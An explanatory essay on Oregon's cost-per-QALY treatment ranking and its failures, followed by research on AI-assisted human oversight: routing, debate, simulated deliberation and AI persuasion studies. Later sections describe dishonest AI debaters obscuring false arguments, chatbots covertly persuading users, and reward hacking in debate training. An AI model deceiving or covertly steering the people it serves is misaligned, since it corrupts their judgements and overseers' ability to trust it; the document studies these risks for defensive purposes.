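The commission's first list, from May 1990, ranked treatments by their cost per QALY. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress. The OTA's evaluation works through the calculation for surgery for chronic ear infections. Doctors estimated how patients would be doing five years later, and a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians supplied the quality weights.

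| State after five years | Quality weight | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning, and limits on recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Average quality | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

Surgery raises average quality by 0.241. Over 69 years that makes 16.6 QALYs, and at $1,500 per operation each QALY costs $90.

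The doctors' estimate that 15% of untreated patients would die of an ear infection looks badly wrong. If only 1% would die and the other 14% would recover fully, the benefit falls to 0.10 and the cost per QALY rises to $215. A single doubtful answer can therefore change the result by a factor of 2.4.

The list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, about level with caps for exposed teeth, according to Baron and Ubel (2001) in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the list, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. They say the list conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner.

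Low prices explain most of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capping a tooth costs $60 and raises someone's quality of life by 0.1 for five years, while removing an inflamed appendix costs $6,000 and gives someone 50 more years in good health. Both treatments cost $120 per QALY, so they get the same rank, and capping 100 teeth counts as much as saving one life.

The commissioners abandoned the formula. They sorted the treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories after 47 community meetings about what the public valued. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. Within each category, they ranked treatments by how much they benefit a patient, regardless of cost. Then they went through the list line by line and moved treatments by hand. The final list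 had 709 lines, and in 1991 the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

### The federal objection

In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan. Terdal includes the letter, in which the health department objects that the list rests partly on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. That premise conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The department blamed the telephone survey in particular, because people without a disability tend to underrate life with one. The commission had also noticed that respondents who had experienced a health problem rated it as less severe than those who hadn't.

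The survey's weights could discriminate against disabled people. Life in bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, got a weight of 0.44, so a treatment that saved someone's life but left them in that state would get less than half the credit of one that led to full recovery. Disabled people's own weights would narrow this gap but, like patients' weights for hip pain, would make a cure look less valuable.

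Oregon replied that the survey had affected the list only slightly. But the state's own analysis showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161.

The commission then removed the survey answers and relied more on its own judgement. The government approved the new plan in March 1993. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items kept almost the same rank, even though the method was entirely different. Both methods may have reflected the same underlying priorities, or the commissioners may have moved treatments back to the ranks they thought were right.

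### Bad data, a bad formula or a missing value?

The data were poor. In *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), the OTA found that 38% of respondents had given at least one logically inconsistent answer. Eight people rated the best state of health in the survey below the worst. The commission kept all the answers so that the sample would still represent the state. Half of the respondents in poverty had been inconsistent, compared with 37% of the rest, so dropping everyone who gave inconsistent answers would have underrepresented the group the plan was for.

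Some of the worst weights came from the commission's arithmetic rather than from what people thought. According to the survey, someone loses 0.11 of a year of healthy life for each year they have loss of consciousness from seizures or a coma, but 0.22 for each year they are overweight or have acne. Interviewers had described a person with several severe problems at once, then removed the problems one at a time. The commission took each change in the score as the weight of the problem removed. Loss of consciousness was removed first, when the person was still in a terrible state, so the score changed little. Using a wheelchair was the last problem left, so its weight was the full difference between the score for that problem alone and the score for the best state of health. That weight was about seven times as large as in an earlier Californian survey.

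People also tend to overestimate how bad mild problems are. Baron and Ubel cite a study in which people rated life with a small, almost painless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100, which implies that the cyst is about a twelfth as bad as death. Errors like this favour cheap, minor treatments. If capping a tooth is really worth 0.01 a year instead of 0.1, its cost per QALY rises from $120 to $1,200, far more than the appendix operation's.

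Better data might not have been enough. The physician David Hadorn argued that the list failed because people want to put life-saving treatment first, even when the money would produce more health elsewhere. This priority is called the "rule of rescue", a name that *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* traces to the ethicist Albert Jonsen, who wrote in 1986 that "we throw a rope to the drowning". Oregon's respondents could not express it, because the survey only asked them how bad it would be to live with various problems. It still influenced treatment decisions after the list was finished. Bodenheimer describes a health plan that paid $75,000 for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour to have chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, even though the treatment was below the funding line and its benefit was unproven.

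DiPrete and Coffman blame the formula, saying it can measure what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. This is only partly right. The formula gives more credit for relieving a worse condition, but it gives no extra priority to the people who are worst off.

Baron and Ubel suspect that the people who reject such lists are making a mistake too. People choosing between options focus on the feature that seems most important and neglect the rest. In one study, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. But when researchers asked similar people how many lives the expensive programme would need to save to be as good as the cheaper one, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the cheaper programme was better.

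To test this idea on health care, they asked volunteers, for each of 16 treatments, how many lives saved would be as good as giving the treatment to 100 people. They divided the answers by cost and showed each volunteer the ranked list that their answers implied. The volunteers tended to move expensive treatments up, with an average correlation of 0.43 between a treatment's cost and how far it moved up. Putting the number of patients first on every line didn't change this.

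Since each list came from a single person's answers, disagreement between people can't explain the result. But the expensive treatments included appendicitis surgery and a liver transplant, so some volunteers may have been following the rule of rescue rather than ignoring cost. Baron and Ubel accept that this rule could be an additional factor. The volunteers had found the study online, and about a quarter of them seemed to misunderstand the question about lives.

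A few more small questions could help separate these explanations. If people overrate mild problems, the conflict should shrink when they rate those problems more carefully. Baron and Ubel found that people gave lower ratings, which came closer to the ranking they wanted, when they were first asked whether a treatment does more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. If people neglect cost, the conflict should shrink when they choose directly between capping 100 teeth and doing one appendix operation for the same $6,000. If they think rescue has special value, they should prefer saving ten people who are dying now to preventing ten otherwise similar deaths next year. On the present evidence, Oregon probably had bad data and also left out a value that people hold.

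### How errors combine

Even without blunders, errors compound when factors are multiplied. Suppose a formula multiplies five factors, each typically wrong by 20%, or a factor of 1.2. If all five are too high, the result is too high by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, so the exponent is typically the square root of the number of factors, and the result is off by a factor of 1.2 to the power of √5, or about 1.5.

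A ranking compares two such results, so it is even less certain. If each result is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the ratio between them is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. When one treatment really is 1.8 times as cost-effective as another, the formula will put them in the wrong order about one time in six.

Errors can distort a result more when values are subtracted than when they are multiplied. Suppose a mild condition has a quality weight of 0.95 without treatment and 0.98 with it. Overstating the untreated weight by 0.02 reduces the calculated benefit from 0.03 to 0.01, so k is 3.

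Other errors don't change a ranking. If a survey doubles the benefit of every treatment, every cost per QALY halves and the order stays the same. Errors that do change the order matter only if they move a treatment across the funding line. When the OTA adjusted Oregon's weights for inconsistent answers, 49 of the 709 treatments moved by ten lines or more, but none crossed the funding line. By then the categories largely determined the order, so the original formula would probably have been more sensitive to the adjustment.

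### A threshold instead of a ranking

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. Its committees compare a treatment's extra cost per QALY with a threshold, rather than trying to rank every treatment. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 for many years, and in December 2025 the British government announced that it would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 in 2026.

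NICE has also faced pressure from the rule of rescue. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* recounts how, in 2005, the health secretary questioned a local decision not to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for one patient. The local officials reversed their decision, and others did the same. After more such cases, NICE relaxed its threshold in 2009 for life-extending treatments for people close to death.

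In 2022 NICE replaced that exception with a weight for severity. It multiplies the QALYs a treatment adds by 1.2 if patients would otherwise lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of the healthy life they could expect, and by 1.7 if they would lose at least 18 QALYs, or 95%. With the new threshold and the higher weight, NICE can accept a cost of up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY. Its committees can also take account of weak evidence and of benefits that QALYs leave out.

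The health ministry could use these weights in its own formula, which so far gives no priority to people who are worse off. A weight of 1.7 would raise the value of £1 million of vaccination from 100 to 170. If a year of severe hip pain is as bad as losing 0.3 years of healthy life, surgery would be worth 180 and would still come first. If it is as bad as losing 0.2 years, the middle of the range from the surveys, surgery would be worth 120 and vaccination would come first. The ranking depends on both numbers, so the ministry would have to settle them together.

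A severity weight applies to every treatment, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas moving one treatment by hand settles only that case. But errors that leave a ranking intact can still distort decisions based on a threshold. If a survey makes every benefit look twice as large as it is, NICE will approve treatments that cost twice as much per QALY as it intended. The threshold can also be wrong. If the health service could buy QALYs elsewhere for £15,000 each, patients lose twice as much health as they gain from every treatment it funds at £30,000 per QALY, leaving severity aside.

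### Checking the parts against the whole

Before anyone acts on the results, researchers can look for problems like Oregon's by comparing what the formula recommends with what people say about whole options.

1. Draw a sample of root questions, such as choices between two complete budgets. Include some random pairs, some extreme ones and the budgets that the formula ranks highest.
2. Ask people who answered the leaf questions to make these choices directly, with all the amounts stated. Repeat some of the questions later.
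3. Set aside any conflict that noise could explain, because the formula has the two budgets nearly level or because people's choices change from day to day.
4. Trace each remaining conflict to its source. Vary each leaf answer across its plausible range, and if that reverses the order, ask that leaf question again in a different format. If it doesn't, ask people for their reasons and look for an attribute that the tree leaves out. If nothing is missing, check whether the formula combines the attributes correctly.
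5. Correct the leaf, the list of attributes or the formula, recalculate every ranking, and test the result on new root questions.

Suppose the formula values £1 million of hip surgery at 120 and £1 million of vaccination at 100, but most people choose vaccination. The ministry learns very little from this, because the order reverses if a year of hip pain is only as bad as losing 0.13 years of healthy life, which is within the range from the surveys. Now suppose people still choose vaccination when the surgery would relieve 2,000 years of pain. Even at 0.13, the surgery is worth 260, against 100 for vaccination. No plausible answer about pain explains the choice, so the ministry should look at its other leaves, such as whether children or the worst off should come first.

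Several of Oregon's problems can be traced in the same way.

| Problem | Likely source | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A draft ranked treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure that many doctors considered untreatable, 166th. The commissioners moved it to 606th. | A leaf about how well the treatment works | Correct the estimate |
| A coma counted for half as much as acne | The formula, which subtracted one answer from another | Ask about a coma on its own |
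| Capped teeth ranked level with appendicitis surgery | Leaves about mild conditions, a missing priority for rescue, or both | Rate mild conditions again and ask about rescue |
| Saving a disabled person's life counted for less | The formula, which used one weight both for curing a disability and for saving a life | Give every life saved the same value |

The last step needs new questions because anyone can make a formula fit the cases they have already seen by adding enough exceptions. If researchers test 100 random pairs and find no real conflict, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all pairs conflict. An AI system that searches for the highest score may still find an option in that 3%, so people also need to check the options it picks.

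### Reflective equilibrium as a working method

Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" for both the process of reaching a settled view and the view itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes starting with the judgements you are most confident about and looking for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise whichever seems less secure, then check everything again.

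In the ministry's case, the leaves and the formula correspond to the principles, and people's choices between whole budgets to the judgements. However, Rawls describes a single person's reflection. If one group answers the leaf questions and another compares the budgets, a conflict may only show that the two groups want different things. Baron and Ubel avoided this problem by showing volunteers the lists made from their own answers.

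Agreement between the parts and the whole doesn't prove that either is right. People who underrate life in a wheelchair will probably do so both when they rate it and when they compare budgets, so the check would miss the error. In Oregon, the challenge came from outside, from disability law and evidence about what disabled people think of their own lives. The process can also produce different results depending on which conflicts people consider first. Some conflicts may never be resolved, as when people accept every step in a chain of ever smaller harms but reject the conclusion.

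### Why not just ask about the whole?

The small questions may seem pointless if people can overrule the formula whenever they dislike the result. Oregon's experience gives this objection some support, because the formula it used before 2008 contributed little beyond a first draft. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) says that the commission had to adjust more than 70% of the lines by hand under that method.

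But people can directly judge only a sample, so something has to extend their judgements to the rest. A list of 709 treatments contains about 251,000 pairs, and an AI system could propose far more budgets than anyone could read. Direct judgements also aren't always better. Someone who puts an expensive treatment first without noticing how many other patients it displaces may change her mind once she sees the numbers. Baron and Ubel therefore recommend that people who doubt a list repeat the procedure that produced it, perhaps more carefully, instead of moving items by intuition.

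The objection is much weaker if people can overrule a result only by changing something that applies to every case. A commissioner who wants appendicitis surgery ranked above capped teeth would have to propose a weight for rescue, and then accept how that weight affects vaccination's rank. If she finds that effect worse than the original problem, she has a reason to reconsider.

Oregon has moved towards this. Since 2008 the commission has calculated scores by multiplying a weight for each category by ratings of how much a condition harms people, how well the treatment works and how often patients need it. Schizophrenia scores 3,600 and a mild sprain scores 2. The commission has had to adjust fewer than 5% of the lines by hand, and the state still ranked treatments by score at the start of 2026, according to the Oregon Legislature (2026).

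The low figure is less impressive than it looks because the commission chose the category weights itself, so much of its judgement now goes in before the calculation instead of after it. Cost only breaks ties. This avoids results like the capped teeth, but it also lets a treatment with a slightly higher score rank above one that costs a hundredth as much. The list therefore no longer shows how to get the most health for the money. But it is a public and accountable way to decide what the state covers, as a coalition of its supporters argued in testimony quoted by The Lund Report, a news outlet. Anyone can see that Oregon gives maternity care 20 times the weight of care for conditions that clear up by themselves, and can argue for a different number.

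## Using AI to help people judge what they cannot judge alone

Few people can say how many child deaths £1 million of vaccination would prevent. AI can help them answer, and researchers can test whether it helped by comparing the answers with the results of vaccine trials. AI can also help people decide how bad a year of severe hip pain is, but researchers have no right answer to compare their judgments with. Almost all the experiments on amplified oversight so far have used questions whose answers can be checked, like the one about vaccination.

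### Ways to help with a leaf

Suppose someone has to answer the vaccination question for the health ministry. An AI assistant could search for trials of the vaccine, pick out the passages about deaths, and leave her to work out the answer. Or two AI systems could debate the question, with one arguing that £1 million would prevent 1.25 deaths and the other that it would prevent 0.4. Each would attack the other's evidence, and she would decide which is right.

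The ministry could also use routing to decide whether to ask her at all. A model answers the question many times, and the ministry accepts its answer if it is nearly always the same and otherwise sends the question to a person.

These methods can be combined. The model could answer the routine leaves, people could answer the doubtful ones using evidence they are given, and the ministry could hold debates on the few that determine the budget. Those few include value judgements, such as whether the worst off should come first.

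### Checking 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested routing and evidence together on the real problem of checking whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. They used 1,918 sentences that skilled human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

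| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| One human rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of raters | 89.3% |
| The same, but raters also see the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Routing improved on the AI alone because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the question went to people. On the 280 sentences routed this way, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority of raters 71.3%. The researchers chose a cut-off that did about as well as any on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

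The figures also imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences it kept. These were about three-quarters of the remaining errors, and better raters couldn't have corrected them because no rater saw them. A ministry that uses routing should therefore also send people a random sample of the answers the model is confident about.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the harder sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 raters, and compared them with no help. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy. Raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time on sentences that the AI got right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters on sentences that the AI got wrong.

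Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, over-reliance made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones. Earlier research suggests that people often accept advice to save effort, and a fluent explanation that ends in a verdict makes this easy. Raters who see only quotations have to weigh the evidence themselves, and the quotations can be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Routing makes over-reliance more harmful because it sends people the sentences on which the AI does badly, and the AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of these.

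Seeing evidence no longer made a measurable difference when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Unaided individuals were now right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate. Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so they gained little from the AI's sources but could still be misled by its verdict.

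This experiment tested only factual questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for questions about values, because humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is true in the sense that something no human would endorse can't be a human value. But a person can misjudge her own values when she is tired or misinformed, so an assistant might still improve her answers.

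### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a training method called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one wins, and training rewards the winner. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, in which case the best way to win would be to tell the truth. The judge would only have to recognise a flaw in an argument after the other side had pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

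A debate can also spare the judge from reading a huge tree of arguments. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska side has no answer. The judge has seen only one line of argument, but if the Alaska side is good at debate, it chose its strongest objection, so its others would probably have failed too.

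Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves a person's judgments only if her ability as a judge is above some threshold. She can then follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, and will correct her biases once someone points them out. Debate makes a weaker judge worse, because she rewards arguments that flatter her biases. Irving and Askell called this "only intuition", and did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

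Judges may need to be above some threshold of skill for training to make debaters more honest, because training reinforces whichever arguments win. Suppose honest arguments beat misleading ones 55% of the time with one judge and 45% of the time with another. Training will tend to make the debaters more honest with the first judge and more misleading with the second, although the judges differ only slightly. The threshold may also vary by question. Someone might be a good enough judge of vaccine trials but not of whether to prioritize the worst off.

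Even a willing judge can go wrong for simple reasons. When Irving and Askell held an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the judge chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about it, so never corrected it. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout their next debate.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this the "obfuscated arguments problem". Suppose a debater claims that shorter waits would save more lives than vaccination, and supports this with 100 steps about missed appointments, late diagnoses and so on. Each step looks 99% likely to be true, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37%. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but not which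 step fails, and whichever step it attacks will look fine to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate that addresses this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion without identifying the faulty step.

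The method is useful only if arguments are stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest 100-step argument may be unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%, but at 99% per step it falls to 37%. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument without stability, so the drawback is that some true conclusions can't be established. This is another reason to keep trees shallow.

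It is less clear how the method would work for a value leaf. People have no agreed way to test a claim like "a year of severe hip pain is as bad as losing 0.3 years of healthy life", so the estimator has nothing obvious to assign a probability to. It could predict how people would answer after careful reflection, but someone would then have to collect those answers.

### What human judges do with a debate

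Early experiments mostly used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues studied debates between people. When judges chose the wrong side, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of cases and had ended the debate after one round in 25%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters and found that most wrong verdicts came from the correct side arguing poorly, often by choosing weak quotations. More patient judges and better debaters might reduce these errors.

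Two more recent trials recruited judges who already held views on the subject. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

| Questions | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
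| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 figures come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with the single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was less than 5 points, which could be chance. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, people kept only about half of the judgements they had initially got right.

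Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They split 507 people among five versions of the experiment. The debate group improved significantly, but it had started well below 50%, perhaps partly by chance, so some of the gain might have happened without the debate. With roughly 100 people in each version, chance could also explain the difference in final scores between debate and the single adviser. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. AI judges didn't benefit consistently, so a ministry couldn't simply replace its human judges with models.

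These trials involve contested facts. There is almost no evidence on moral questions because, as Carro and colleagues explain, researchers can't tell whether someone's judgement has improved when a debate changes her mind about a subjective question. The one exception they cite is their own earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which measured how persuasive the debaters were and used a language model as the judge. If human judges respond in the same way, the side that the debating model already favours would have an advantage in a debate about a value leaf. So there is reasonable evidence that debate helps people judge facts, even when they have strong views, but no good evidence that it helps them make better value judgements.

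### Help without an answer key

An assistant can help with a value leaf without recommending an answer. It can describe what people with severe hip pain can and can't do, quote patients, and do arithmetic. If someone says that a year of severe hip pain is as bad as losing 0.3 years of healthy life, the assistant can tell her that freeing 267 people from pain for a year would be worth as much as saving a child who has 80 years left to live. If she finds that unacceptable, she can revise one of her answers. The assistant can also point out if she gave a different weight last week.

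Researchers still need to know whether such help improves her answers. Without an answer key, they could test whether people stick with their new answers, whether different assistants lead people to the same answers, and whether the answers fit the choices people make between whole budgets.

To measure stability, researchers could ask a participant for the weight before the assistant helps her, straight afterwards, and again some weeks later without the assistant, once she has also heard the best case on the other side. If she says 0.30, then 0.15, then 0.28, the effect of the help has mostly worn off. If she stays near 0.15, the new answer at least survived reflection, but people can also hold firmly to a view that someone talked them into. The order of the arguments can matter too, so researchers should vary it at random and check whether the final answers change.

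One way to measure agreement is to randomly divide the public into two groups and give each a different assistant, with information prepared by different people. Suppose one group's answer is 0.30 and the other's is 0.15, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The answers differ by a factor of 2, so at least one assistant has led people to an answer with an error factor (k) of 1.4 or more. If both groups instead move to about the same new answer, the change is less likely to come from a quirk of one assistant.

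The assistants must be independent, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this for panels of AI judges. In panels of copies of one small model, the correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.95 on one test, so seven judges provided about as much information as one. Mixing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent either. At least one group should therefore get its help from people, such as doctors and patients.

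The final measure tests how well people's answers to the small questions (the leaves) predict their choices between whole options (the root). Suppose a formula built from unaided answers correctly predicts 70% of people's choices between whole budgets, and one built from assisted answers predicts 80%. That would suggest that the help brought out something people care about. People would have to choose between the budgets without the assistant, because otherwise it could push their answers and their choices in the same direction. People also neglect cost when they judge whole options, so better help with the small questions could sometimes make the predictions less accurate.

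All these measures can give wrong results, but researchers can find out how often by first using them on questions with known answers. In the fact-checking experiment, evidence improved raters' judgements, and verdicts misled them whenever the AI was wrong. If evidence scored higher than verdicts on the three measures, calculated without the correct labels, there would be some reason to trust the measures on value leaves. Researchers would need better measures if verdicts scored higher, which could happen because verdicts make people agree with each other and stick to their answers.

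### Imitating citizens who deliberate

A panel of a hundred people that meets for several days can consider only a few questions, while an AI system may face thousands of value judgements. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023), then working on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that small groups of citizens deliberate on a sample of these questions with AI help. His examples ranged from whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke to which drugs are safe enough to approve. Developers would train a language model on records of the deliberations until it could imitate this kind of deliberation on questions that no panel had considered.

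The proposal's subtitle presents it as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an older idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Leike said developers could build the proposed system in the medium term and that it would be much better than the status quo. If the imitation were accurate, the health ministry could get a considered answer to every value leaf for the cost of a few panels.

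So far, simulated citizens have not been accurate. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models the profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. Their main model's answers differed from those of real people in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. On one question about family policy, every simulated citizen chose an option that only 61% of real respondents preferred. The simulations were no better than chance at predicting which of two groups would support a policy more.

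A model can give the same answer every time to a question that divides the public, so its consistency is weak evidence that people agree. If the ministry used the model's confidence to decide which value leaves to send to people, some of the most divisive ones might never reach a person.

Much of the opinion change in the simulated discussions did not come from hearing other views. Agents replied to each other and gave reasons for both sides, and between 35% and 50% of them changed their position over three rounds. But in five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own contributions. The researchers also simulated a real 2017 deliberation about whether to finish building two South Korean nuclear reactors, using the survey records of 498 people. The agents matched neither the real panel's opinions at the start nor the way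 those opinions changed.

Jang and colleagues gave profiles to general-purpose models. Leike would instead train a model on records of real deliberation, which could work much better. Developers could test this by leaving some panels out of the training data and checking whether the model predicts each panel's initial views and how far and in which direction they shifted. They should also check that the model's answers depend on what the simulated participants tell each other. Even if the model passed these tests, the ministry would need to convene real panels on a random sample of new questions, since the model might fail on questions unlike those it learned from.

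Simulated deliberation may already be useful for bringing out arguments and perspectives. Jang and colleagues suggest this more modest use instead of predicting what the public would decide. Before a real panel discusses whether the worst off should come first, for example, the organisers could use a simulation to find objections they had missed.

### When help becomes persuasion

An assistant that is good at explaining is likely to be good at persuading too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a policy, had them chat about it with either a person or an AI, and asked again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and prepared in advance. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a chat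 about something else. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It wrote about 300 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was only about as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

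This helps explain why a single adviser can do so much damage, and it supports using debate, in which an opponent has a reason to point out false claims. But a judge who can't tell which claims are false may also be unable to tell which rebuttals are false.

Another experiment seems more reassuring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had shifted by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation shifted support for the proposal by 21 points.

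The covert arguments had little effect partly because they rarely appeared. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among the people the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as the open conversation's.

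Answering value questions with an AI assistant is much more like the open conversation than like everyday use. The person has agreed to discuss the subject on which the assistant could influence her, she gives it her full attention, and she may do so hundreds of times. The results from everyday use are therefore only weak evidence that the assistant won't influence her.

For a rough calculation of how persuasion could change an exchange rate, suppose the public is evenly split between two programmes, and that when one programme is worth twice as much as another, people choose it 75% of the time. If persuasion moves the split to 71–29, the ratio of the programmes' values estimated with a Bradley-Terry model will rise from 1 to about 1.8. A 1-point shift would change the ratio by less than 3%. Open persuasion could therefore use up most of the error allowed by a target k of 2, and asking more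 people wouldn't help if they all used the same assistant.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This supports asking important questions again after a delay and training on the later answers. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a change that fades wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Researchers can also make persuasion harder by recording each person's answer before she sees any help and by showing her evidence without a verdict. Limiting the assistant to short replies helps, but AI limited to replies of human length still shifted opinions by about 10 points. Researchers can also give no credit for claims nobody can check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), judges of mathematical answers are told to mark an answer wrong if it relies on an advanced result without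 proving it, because the debater might have invented the result. A health ministry could similarly tell people to ignore any claim that doesn't link to a source they can open. Outside auditors can also look for covert persuasion, since, as Velez and colleagues point out, it has to appear in what a chatbot writes.

The most direct check is to measure how far an assistant can push people's answers. With participants' consent, researchers could instruct one version to make hip pain seem as bad as possible and another to make it seem mild. Suppose the two groups end up at 0.26 and 0.16. These answers differ by a factor of 1.6, so the middle of the range is within a factor of 1.3 of both, and the ministry may decide to accept that much influence. If the groups end up at 0.40 and 0.10, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of 2 or more. The ministry would then do better to give everyone the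 same fixed set of facts and leave the assistant out of that question.

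## Training a system on the judgements and testing it

Once the health ministry has a formula and a range for each exchange rate, it can try to build them into an AI system that drafts budgets. Developers have three main ways to do this. They can train a reward model on people's choices between budgets, write a rubric (a checklist of criteria, each worth a number of points), or describe the ministry's values in ordinary language and train the system to apply them.

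| Method | What people supply | Where the exchange rates are |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Choices between pairs of budgets | Inside the model, where nobody can read them directly |
| Rubric | Criteria and points | In the points |
| Written statement | Principles, often with examples | Mostly in the trained system's own judgement |

A reward model can learn preferences that people never put into words, such as a dislike of budgets that favour one town. To find its exchange rates, though, the ministry has to test it on repeated comparisons, varying the amounts until the model scores the other option higher. Anyone can read a rubric and correct a single line of it. A written statement is the most flexible of the three, because a system can apply its principles to cases nobody foresaw.

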